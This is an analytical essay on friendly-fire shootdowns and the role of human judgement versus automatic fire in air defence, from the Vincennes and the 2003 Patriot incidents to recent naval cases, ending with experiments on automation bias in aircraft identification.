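Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not consider the F-14 label a critical error. He argued that the contact would still have been a possible enemy without it, and that the crew would have done much the same. He may be right about the formal procedure, but sailors have some reason to keep checking an aircraft they believe is unknown, and most of the command centre stopped asking what this one was after the F-14 announcement.

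Even a real F-14 would probably not have been attacking. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and two airliners. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February, so none of those 125 is known to have attacked a ship. The gunfight made an attack more likely than usual, since Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle in April, but the crew had no record of an F-14 bombing a ship.

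### The reports of a descent

The radar showed the airliner climbing throughout its flight, but in roughly the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers turned the key, he heard that it was descending towards him. These reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed information about aircraft to the officers. He feared that the officers had forgotten the aircraft during the gunfight, so he repeated his reports in every gap on the circuit, and by the end he was shouting.

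Fogarty had to rely on memory for much of this because the ship's recorder did not cover that circuit, and memory was unreliable. One sailor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which was its altitude as the wreck fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

Navy medical officers who advised Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the petty officer was certain an F-14 was attacking, so his mind rejected figures that didn't fit an attack. Fogarty also considered a simpler error, that the petty officer may have confused the altitude and distance figures on his display, or called out only the distance, which listeners took for altitude. An aircraft's distance falls steadily as it approaches, even if it is climbing.

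Another explanation is a mix-up over the numbers that ships give to contacts. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides was using. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the system then reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so when someone asked about 4474, they got that jet's details. This account fits one detail on the tapes, which show that an operator briefly selected the other aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner at about 445 knots, although it never exceeded 385 before the missile hit.

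Fogarty rejected a mix-up because two aircraft never shared the number 4131, but a person could still have used the old number, 4474. The timing is a better objection, because the ship's computer dropped 4474 within a minute of that selection, before or about when the reports of a descent began. Confusion over numbers could have started the belief that the aircraft was fast and descending, but it can hardly explain reports that continued until launch.

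### Which mode the ship was in

Singer (2009), a specialist on military robotics, lists four Aegis modes in *In the Loop?*: semi-automatic; automatic; "automatic special", in which people set priorities and the computer decides how to carry them out; and "casualty", in which the system does whatever it calculates is best to keep the ship from being hit. He writes that the Vincennes was in semi-automatic mode.

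Fogarty did not name the mode, but his record of button presses supports Singer. In the two minutes before launch, the operator who supervised the missiles pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide them. The system blocked these requests because the anti-air warfare coordinator, an officer at another console, had not authorised them. That officer kept pressing "engage" without first choosing a weapon, and each time received a message to select one.

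Rogers turned his key at 10:24:05, and three seconds later the coordinator pressed the correct button. The missile supervisor then obtained a guidance radar, confirmed the order aloud and, at 10:24:19, pressed "firing authorize". The first missile launched three seconds later. A system in automatic mode would not have needed people to take all these steps.

The ship had some automatic rules switched on. One sent every contact an IFF query once a minute. Another labelled unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies, but only if they were flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. Others could warn operators about approaching contacts without firing at them. Censors blacked out the first entry in the published list, so that rule might have allowed automatic fire at some other kind of target. If so, it did not launch these missiles, because people completed every step of the launch.

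One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was broken. The other was in automatic mode but had "hold fire" on, which apparently blocked it from firing. This made no difference to the airliner, which was still eight miles away when the missile hit it.

There is no sign that anyone switched off automatic fire for the missiles that morning. The crew were not using it. The override was an order to fire, based on human judgement that partly contradicted the radar measurements.

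### Misread data, trust in the machine and poor displays

The tapes and testimony contradict much of Singer's account, in which the crew trusted the computer over the hard data. Singer writes that the computer displayed the airliner with a symbol that made it look like an F-14, but people supplied both the "assumed enemy" label and the F-14 tag. He also writes that none of the 18 people in the command team was willing to challenge the computer. One officer, however, noticed the contact slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Singer says the Navy's confidence in Aegis gave the crew authority to fire without asking a senior officer, but Rogers asked his superior and received permission, on condition that he warned the aircraft first.

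Aegis did not identify the aircraft's type, so the crew could not have deferred to it on that question. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to recognise types of aircraft, and that people still had to judge this themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* likewise describes the system as automatic except for identification.

Singer is right in a narrower sense. The identification supervisor accepted a reading from his equipment without checking that the range gate was over the aircraft, which is automation bias on a small scale. Once an operator had put the tag "F-14" on a large screen, that guess looked as authoritative as the measured speed and course beside it.

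There is better evidence that people misread or ignored correct data. Rogers's adviser had a display in front of him that would have shown the aircraft climbing. According to Crist, he passed on reports that it was descending without checking them against the display. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". This is nearly the opposite of trusting the computer over one's own judgement.

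The sailors who sent the radio warnings correctly gave the aircraft's height as 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21 and 10,000 at 10:22. Anyone who compared the three messages would have known that it was climbing.

The crew of the Sides, a frigate without Aegis about 18 miles from the Vincennes, judged the same aircraft more accurately. The frigate's captain noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was emitting no radar signals. At least one of his sailors thought it was a regular passenger flight. The comparison is a little unfair to the crew of the Vincennes, because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading towards it. But it shows that people could identify the aircraft correctly without a more advanced machine.

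The system's design also made the crew's errors harder to catch. The four large screens in front of Rogers and his advisers showed a contact's position, course, speed and label, but not its current altitude. To find the altitude, a person had to read a small text display on his own console. Rogers usually did not use his console, because he thought his operators were better at using theirs. Crowe recommended adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens and redesigning the displays so that captains could pick out crucial information. Jaffe, the engineer Ding describes, had asked for a similar indicator in the 1970s.

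The petty officer's own console showed the right altitude, so the displays can't be blamed for his first false report. But they help explain why nobody corrected it. If the word "ascending" had been on a screen that everyone was watching, somebody would probably have contradicted him.

The way Rogers organised his crew removed another check. He had seated his most trusted air-warfare officer beside him as an adviser and had him report to the fleet commander by radio. This left the coordinator's post to a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying for it. Fogarty thought that the petty officer considered this coordinator weak and took on some of his role. As a result, the person giving the least reliable reports was also the most insistent.

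Training had not prepared the crew for this kind of decision either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, they had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat. In an exercise in May, they had picked out 17 attackers among many other aircraft, mainly by using a secure IFF mode that only friendly aircraft can answer. That method cannot distinguish an airliner from an enemy, because neither can answer.

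### How much the false reports mattered

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer, but found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received. Fogarty's reviewers disagreed about the reports of a descent.

Crowe doubted that the reports of a descending aircraft decided whether Rogers fired. He reasoned that an aircraft at nine miles and 13,000 feet could still attack whether it was climbing or descending. The aircraft had taken off from a military airfield during a battle, was heading straight for the ship and was not answering, and Rogers had very little time. But Crist thought the adviser's last report, of an aircraft descending rapidly straight at the ship, "may have been pivotal".

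Rogers's behaviour when the aircraft was 20 miles away gives Crist some support. By then the crew had labelled it an F-14, it had not answered warnings, Rogers had his superior's permission to fire, and his adviser was asking to engage. He still held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He changed his mind during the next 80 seconds or so, and the most striking new information in that time was the report that the aircraft was descending.

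However, the aircraft had also come more than eight miles closer. Rogers believed that his missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, and Iran had Maverick missiles that could hit a ship from up to 13 miles away. He might have fired at the same moment even if no one had reported a descent. The distance and the reports changed in the same short period, and the evidence doesn't show how much each influenced his decision.

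Crowe's argument is less convincing if the false report is compared with a true one instead of with no report. If the adviser had said that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet, Rogers would have had a reason to doubt that it was attacking. One officer had already suggested that it was an airliner, and Rogers had acknowledged him with a raised hand. A second warning, based on a figure that anyone could check, would have been harder to dismiss.

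### Would automatic fire have spared the airliner?

An automatic system would not have panicked or misheard an altitude, but whether it would have fired depends on the rule people gave it. The rules in this table are hypothetical. The result for each follows from the data on the tapes.

| Rule for automatic fire | Would it have fired? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any approaching "assumed enemy" within 20 miles | Yes, about 80 seconds before Rogers did | The standing order had supplied the label |
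| The same, with a military IFF reply matched to the contact | No | The central computer recorded only Mode III |
| The same, if the contact is also descending | No | The airliner climbed throughout |
| Contacts below 1,000 feet flying faster than 500 knots | No | The airliner was that low only just after take-off, and never that fast |

The broad rule about assumed enemies is plausible because it is close to what Rogers told his superior he would do, which was to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. A machine would have carried out that plan on time. Rogers hesitated, which gave the crew more than a minute to discover their mistake, but they made another one instead. The power to veto an automatic shot would not have helped much either, because the people responsible for using it believed they were watching an F-14.

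A rule that let the system fire only at descending aircraft would have saved everyone on board, because the machine would have used the radar's altitude readings instead of the petty officer's mistaken report of a descent. This is the best argument that human judgement caused the deaths. But it assumes that the people who wrote the rule would have included altitude trends, which the designers of the displays had left out. The rule would also miss an attacker that flew level or climbed before releasing its weapons.

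A captain in the strait had a plausible reason to choose the narrow rule about low, fast contacts. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser there mainly by pointing to the Silkworm, an anti-ship missile that Iran could launch from the coast and that would reach a ship in seconds. Automatic fire restricted to such missiles would have protected the ship from the threat that left the least time to decide. Rogers would still have decided whether to fire on Flight 655, and would presumably have made the same mistake.

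Automatic rules can also behave in ways their users don't expect. One of the ship's alert rules covered approaching aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 flew through that range, yet Fogarty found that no contact set off an alert during the engagement. The published description gives no reason. Perhaps the rule had a further condition, or nobody had activated it. If the same uncertainty had applied to a firing rule, Rogers could not have been sure what his ship would do.

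The broad rule would have endangered other flights too. Oman's air traffic control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July, about 250 a day, and air routes covered at least half of the gulf. Ten flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown. Under the standing order, each would have started as an assumed enemy, so any that passed within 20 miles of the ship on an approaching course could have met the conditions for automatic fire.

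### Other decisions to fire

An officer can also be right to fire on evidence almost as thin. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley of the British destroyer HMS Gloucester saw a radar contact leave the Kuwaiti coast and head towards American ships. It looked much like the American attack aircraft that had been returning over the same waters, sometimes without working IFF. Riley had it shot down, and it turned out to be an Iraqi Silkworm missile. Afterwards he couldn't say how he had known. The psychologist Gary Klein later suggested that Riley had picked up on the contact appearing slightly further from the coast than those aircraft did, because a missile flies lower.

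If Klein is right, Riley had noticed a real difference that he could not put into words, and no one could have written it into a rule beforehand. This supports leaving some decisions to experienced people. But Riley and Rogers each felt the same certainty about an approaching contact that he could not positively identify, and Riley would have killed an American crew if he had been wrong.

In January 2020 the machine's data were wrong as well. Hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian investigators said that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its direction-finding system, so the airliner appeared to be approaching from a different direction. The operator tried and failed to reach his commanders,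 then fired without their permission. A working radio link might have prevented the shot, but Rogers had one, and his superior approved the engagement without being able to check the identification in the time available.

The most recent American case at sea involved the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes. On 22 December 2024, after more than a year of Houthi missile and drone attacks in the Red Sea, the ship mistook a US Navy F/A-18F for a threat and shot it down with an SM-2 missile, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second American jet and narrowly missed. By the time commanders recognised the mistake, it was too late to send "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, according to Air Force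 Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times summarises the causes as a rapid series of missteps, a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Janes reports that the investigators also found a lack of integrated training. According to an article on Ubiratã Online, the captain had lost track of what was happening around him, and his team in the command centre could not help him recover. The captain of the Vincennes likewise depended on a team that had stopped checking its own work.

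The investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain differently. They concluded that the decisions to shoot were wrong "when measured across the totality of information available" to him, though earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Fogarty had judged Rogers mainly by the information that reached him. By the standard applied to the Gettysburg's captain, Rogers's decision was also wrong, because a console a few feet away showed the airliner climbing.

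The same article on Ubiratã Online mentions an earlier human error in the Red Sea campaign. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone, but a fault in the ship's radar system prevented the missiles from reaching it.

In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, which mistook the jets for enemies during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement does not specify the weapon, though it might suggest a ground-based battery such as Patriot.

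Later reports suggest that a fighter jet shot down the three US F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believe that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single jet may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. American officials had not confirmed this when those reports appeared. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports that in June three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their raid on an American base had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

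If the reports about the F/A-18 are correct, a pilot probably launched the missiles himself, and this was another case of human misidentification. It is not publicly known whether he chose the targets or a controller on the ground assigned them.

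## What happened when automatic fire was left on

The Stark's gun was in standby, and people carried out every step of the Vincennes launch, so neither case shows what happens when a crew leaves automatic fire on with friendly aircraft overhead. The Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are a closer example. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described their operating protocol as "largely automatic". In two weeks they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot attacked a third battery because its radar had locked on to him. Patriot crews also intercepted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. People played a larger part in both shootdowns than "automatic" suggests.

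| | RAF Tornado, 23 March | US Navy F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Disputed; British investigators describe a launch by the crew | Reportedly automatic, with launchers in standby |
| Computer's classification | Radar-homing missile | Ballistic missile |
| What the crew saw | A missile symbol coming straight at them, with no IFF reply | A missile track aimed at them, which others had also reported |
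| Time to decide | About a minute | Seconds |
| Human action | The crew fired | An officer ordered the launchers to ready |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 |

### A minute to decide on the Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. As the pilot began his descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft marked with the symbol for a radar-homing missile. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, got no answer and launched. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both crew members instantly.

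The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover the many radar-homing missiles in use worldwide, and the Tornado bomber met them as it descended to land. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. Iraq fired no radar-homing missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Patriot also had no assigned role against aircraft in this campaign. A battery that ignored radar-homing missiles would therefore have spared the Tornado without letting a real attack through, although nobody could be sure of that beforehand.

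Accounts differ on whether the battery was in automatic mode. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reports that Patriots were then firing automatically unless a human overrode them. The board says the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and then launched. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the war, also concluded that the crew fired, and that it did so in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. The board's account deserves more trust because its members had the witness statements. When the board calls the battery "autonomous", it means that the battery was working without its own link to headquarters.

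The mode probably made little difference. The crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so they would have ordered the shot in semi-automatic mode and allowed it in automatic mode.

Two IFF checks might have changed the battery crew's minds. The battery's equipment was correctly sending queries in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought this omission made the accident more likely. But it may have made no difference that night, because a transponder without power would presumably not have answered in either mode. Investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during its mission.

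The crew also could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Much of the argument for a human decision is that people know things the sensors do not show, but this crew knew little beyond what was on the screen.

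The crew could still have saved the Tornado by waiting. The board judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, though the board's summary does not give how long that would have taken. According to The Times, the aircraft was still about 16 miles from the battery when the missile hit it, so the crew may have had some time to wait. But their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, and it had focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms.

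A veto would therefore probably have saved both men. The crew had the authority to hold fire and about a minute to do so, but nothing on their screen or in their training gave them a reason to.

### The F-16 pilot who fired first

The next day, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. According to AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the pilot fired a radar-homing missile at the battery, causing no American casualties. The missile damaged the radar.

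The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* says the battery was preparing to shoot and the pilot "averted disaster by firing first". The official summaries, from the Defense Science Board and the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), do not give the battery's mode, the computer's classification of the jet, or any sign that the crew meant to fire. A radar lock was also weak evidence of an attack. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying in airspace the batteries were tracking.

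The pilot fired the only shot. According to the Defense Science Board, he believed he was firing at an enemy missile system. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot "did the right thing", because he may not have known that the radar was American. He may have saved his own life if the battery was about to fire, but if it was only tracking him, he endangered American soldiers needlessly. Like the Patriot crew the day before, he mistook a friendly contact for a threat and fired in self-defence, but no computer had selected his target.

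### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot crews put their launchers in standby but stay in automatic mode. Readying a launcher would therefore fire a missile if the computer already had a target. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have readied the launcher.

Hawley thinks ballistic missile engagements require more automated support than semi-automatic mode provides, and commanders might have rejected the mode for that reason. Breaking Defense reports that the aim was to keep the system tracking threats and able to fire at a moment's notice.

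Ten days later, shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over Iraq. In his last email home, he had named Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), CENTCOM found that a Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, where staff also marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, detected what seemed to be the same missile and decided that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the missile was real.

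A Texas television reporter had accompanied the second battery earlier in the war. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) tells its crew's side of the story, drawing on unnamed Army sources. The crew had seen many false missile tracks, but this one looked different. Their screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at their position. With seconds left, an officer in the command centre ordered them to bring up their launchers, and two missiles launched before anyone could check the target's speed.

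In Hawley's account, this officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the battery was in automatic mode. CENTCOM's findings support the sequence of events but do not confirm the misunderstanding. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's reworded version of an NBC story, reports that the summary describes an order putting the battery in "launch status", after which two interceptors were launched. The summary also says staff broke the procedures for obtaining that status, but does not explain how. The quoted passages mention neither automatic mode nor standby.

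The launch was most likely unintended, though CENTCOM never publicly confirmed this. The Washington Post reports that the officer ordered the launch of two missiles, which would mean nobody misunderstood the order. But the wording that NBC News Clone quotes is closer to Hawley's version, and 13 years before Hawley published his account, Riggs had described an order that set off an automated launch.

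The misunderstanding may have mattered less than it seems to, because the same summary describes staff who believed they had to launch an interceptor quickly. If the launchers had only come to ready, somebody might still have ordered the shot a few seconds later on the same evidence. Those extra seconds could have saved White only if the crew had used them to look again.

The officer had almost no time for a veto after the launch. Navy officials told White's father that his son saw the missiles rise and tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. The Army board that wanted to reprimand the officer believed he had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. He would have had to realise the missiles had launched, doubt the target and order an abort in that time. A CENTCOM spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the reprimand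 apparently went no further.

White died even though an override was already in force. The override failed because it was a launcher setting whose effect depended on a second setting, and the officer who released it was apparently thinking only of the first.

### A misread fighter or a phantom missile

Whether a few more seconds would have helped depends on what the radars were showing. CENTCOM concluded that the crews had misidentified White's F/A-18. Hawley thinks the crews were tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that White's aircraft happened to be nearby. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type of Patriot missile that uses its own radar in the last part of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. In Hawley's account, the interceptors' radars detected no ballistic missile and picked up White's aircraft instead.

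In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol says that Patriot batteries stood so close together that one might have picked up another's radar signals and calculated a phantom target from them. He also says that interceptors turned sharply to reach the friendly jets, as they would if the crews had launched them at something else. *Machine Failing* attributes the F/A-18 shootdown to these "ghost tracks", but says they played no part in the Tornado shootdown.

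If the computer had misread the jet, checking its speed would probably have exposed the mistake. An Iraqi missile could reach about 1,000 metres a second, while a fighter might be flying at 250. Riggs explains that the operators could display a track's speed by pressing one tab on the screen. But if the track was a phantom, its calculated speed might have been as false as its position, and the crew would have needed evidence from outside the Patriot network, such as another radar that had detected no launch.

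In either case, the reports that seemed to confirm one another were weaker evidence than the crews thought. Suppose a battery shows a false missile near one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If two batteries make such errors independently, both will be wrong about only one aircraft in a million, so a second report is excellent confirmation. But if the two radars cause the error by interfering with each other, both batteries will usually be wrong together, for nearly one aircraft in 1,000, and the second report adds almost nothing. A matching report from the command centre would also add almost nothing if its information came from the batteries.

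Investigators could not settle the question from taped radar data, as they had for the Vincennes. According to Riggs, none of the electronic recorders in the battery's battalion was working, so the reconstruction depends largely on what people remembered.

An internal Army report that Riggs cites says that a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks before the invasion, but that nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs was in Kuwait watching soldiers study an apparent missile on their screens when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Crews knew that some missiles on their screens were not real, but they could not practise identifying them because the company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks.

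### The nine missiles that Patriot stopped

Doubt could also have led to deaths. On 20 March a Patriot battery shot down the first Iraqi missile fired at Kuwait. Army commanders credited it with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters of the 101st Airborne Division at a nearby assembly area. A soldier from the control station told Riggs that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

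The Army says Patriot destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes, which other sensors also observed, and one probable success. The Army's claim met scepticism at first because the Army had greatly exaggerated Patriot's record in 1991. In April 2003 the only public evidence of an intercept was a photograph of a wrecked missile in the desert, and experts told the Los Angeles Times that the missile might have failed by itself. The board's later findings are stronger evidence, although the Army's Patriot office and Raytheon were among those who briefed it.

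*Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes a less favorable count by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank. Using an Army report, she counted 23 Iraqi launches. Patriot intercepted nine of the missiles, one blew itself up, and four were out of range. She thought Patriot should have stopped the other nine. The Defense Science Board counted only missiles that threatened areas Patriot had orders to defend, so both counts can be right if those nine were heading elsewhere.

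None of the missiles, including those that got through, killed coalition troops or caused them damage, which is a reason not to assume that each intercept prevented many deaths. But Patriot engaged the missiles that were heading for defended areas, so those were more dangerous than the rest.

The board's public summary does not give the mode or date of each intercept, so it is unclear how many of them needed automatic fire. The speed and complexity that Hawley stresses are a good reason to let a computer calculate the intercept and time the launch, but they don't show that a person could not have approved the target first. A crew with three minutes of warning could take 20 seconds to confirm that a missile was real and leave the rest to the computer.

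The board's description of the attacks also supports this. The board called the missiles relatively slow and said that the automatic protocol was designed for heavy attacks, whereas Patriot engaged nine missiles in 30 days. However, crews had less time because the missiles had short ranges and commanders wanted to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons. Crews could probably have approved most of these shots if the missiles came one at a time, but it would have been much harder if several arrived together.

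The ten-day standby period between the two shootdowns could provide a better test, because somebody had to bring a launcher to ready before a battery could fire. Any intercept in that period would show that crews could sometimes complete this step in time. If all nine intercepts came earlier, the evidence for requiring a human step would be weaker.

Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood the system down after the first shootdown until it understood the cause. This would have saved White, but it would also have exposed troops to every missile that Patriot stopped between the Tornado's loss and his death.

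The Defense Science Board recommended a less drastic protocol with more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also expected future wars to be harder, with crews facing aircraft and missiles at once. In such a war, an extra human step might do more harm than it would have in 2003.

### Five minutes without a ceasefire

None of the friendly-fire cases from 2024 to 2026 described earlier has been shown to involve automatic fire. The USS Gettysburg shooting in December 2024 is still relevant to the value of a veto, because the ship fired twice and somebody could have intervened between the shots.

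The Houthis had just launched drones and cruise missiles at the ship's strike group, sooner than the crew expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The first jet's crew saw the Gettysburg launch a missile and assumed it was aimed at a drone they had also been looking for. They realized they were in danger only when the missile turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit.

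A second Super Hornet was approaching the carrier about a minute behind the first, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw the Gettysburg fire another missile, which turned toward them and narrowly missed.

Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might be firing at friendly aircraft. According to the Navy investigation quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain, who could have intervened, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. An order within the first minute might have protected the second crew.

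A veto after launch would have been a poor safeguard even if the officer had been quicker. Only the people in the aircraft could see the mistake, and not until a missile was heading for them. Their warning then had to reach someone who believed it and had the authority to stop the firing. The Patriot officer in 2003 had even less time, and White had no link to the battery that was shooting at him.

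### Crews that refused to fire

Riggs reports that on the night White died, his companion's F/A-18 also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screens of another Patriot battery, about 100 miles further south. The officers there had orders to launch. They had more time because they were further back, and they waited to examine the flight data, which nobody had done for White. The second jet returned safely to its carrier.

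This is the best evidence that a human check could have saved White. The two crews belonged to the same Army, used the same equipment and faced a similar false track within a short time of each other. The most obvious difference was that the northern battery had less time, since it believed a missile was seconds from hitting it. But the officers in the south also had to disregard an order, which a crew trained to trust the system might not have done.

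The next day, according to Riggs's sources, the northern battery's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the crew had no contact with the command centre. The crew had authority to shoot in that situation but held their fire because they no longer trusted the system. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. If the battery had been firing automatically with its launchers ready, it might have attacked some of them.

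These accounts come from anonymous soldiers, who had reason to present their units as careful. The Air Force also withdrew the batteries' authority to fire after White's death, which fits poorly with the accounts, though a battery without communications may not yet have received that order.

If Riggs's sources are right, the northern crew was right to refuse, but they hadn't checked each target as the southern crew had. They no longer trusted anything on the screen. If one of the 15 tracks had been a real missile, the same decision would have let it through.

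## Can operators tell when the machine is wrong?

The two Patriot crews that Riggs describes were right to hold fire, but a veto is useful in general only if operators reject a larger share of wrong shots than of right ones. Combat seldom reveals either rate, because investigators rarely study the shots that crews refuse. In an experiment, researchers know which targets are hostile, so they can measure both rates.

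### Identification aids for riflemen

Some of this research began with aids for soldiers carrying rifles. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) describes two devices that let a soldier query a possible target by microwave or laser. A friendly soldier's equipment sends back a signal, but, as with IFF, the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that the target is an enemy. Soldiers can therefore trust such an aid too much or too little. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) noted that earlier studies had often found both errors.

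Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested volunteers with a simulated aid of this kind. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises the work for Canada's defence research agency. The team counted how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends, then compared their willingness to shoot with the best policy for an aid of that accuracy. Participants were poor at estimating the aid's reliability, and relied on it as much as they trusted it. When told its true reliability, they relied on it about as much as they should have. In a later experiment, a symbol that faded as reliability fell made participants better at telling friend from enemy. Bryant does not give the number of participants or the aid's accuracy, so the size of these effects is unclear.

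This remedy works only if someone knows the system's true reliability and tells the operators. Before the 2003 war, testers knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but nobody taught the crews about it.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* compares people's shooting when a rifle-mounted aid was right every time with their shooting when it was right 60 per cent of the time. The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets they shot, but had no statistically significant effect on how many threats they missed. The published statistics imply only 12 participants, so the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect on missed threats.

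### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that is closer to air defence. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

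Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the influence of the advice, because random advice matches the participant's answer about half the time. If participants changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

Most participants had little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely better than chance. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25 per cent of the time.

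Horowitz and Kahn also compared how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one with how often they switched from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice and knew little about AI, about half of these switches were to the right answer, so they could not tell good advice from bad. Among those who had also done badly during practice but knew the most about AI, the share was nearly 70 per cent.

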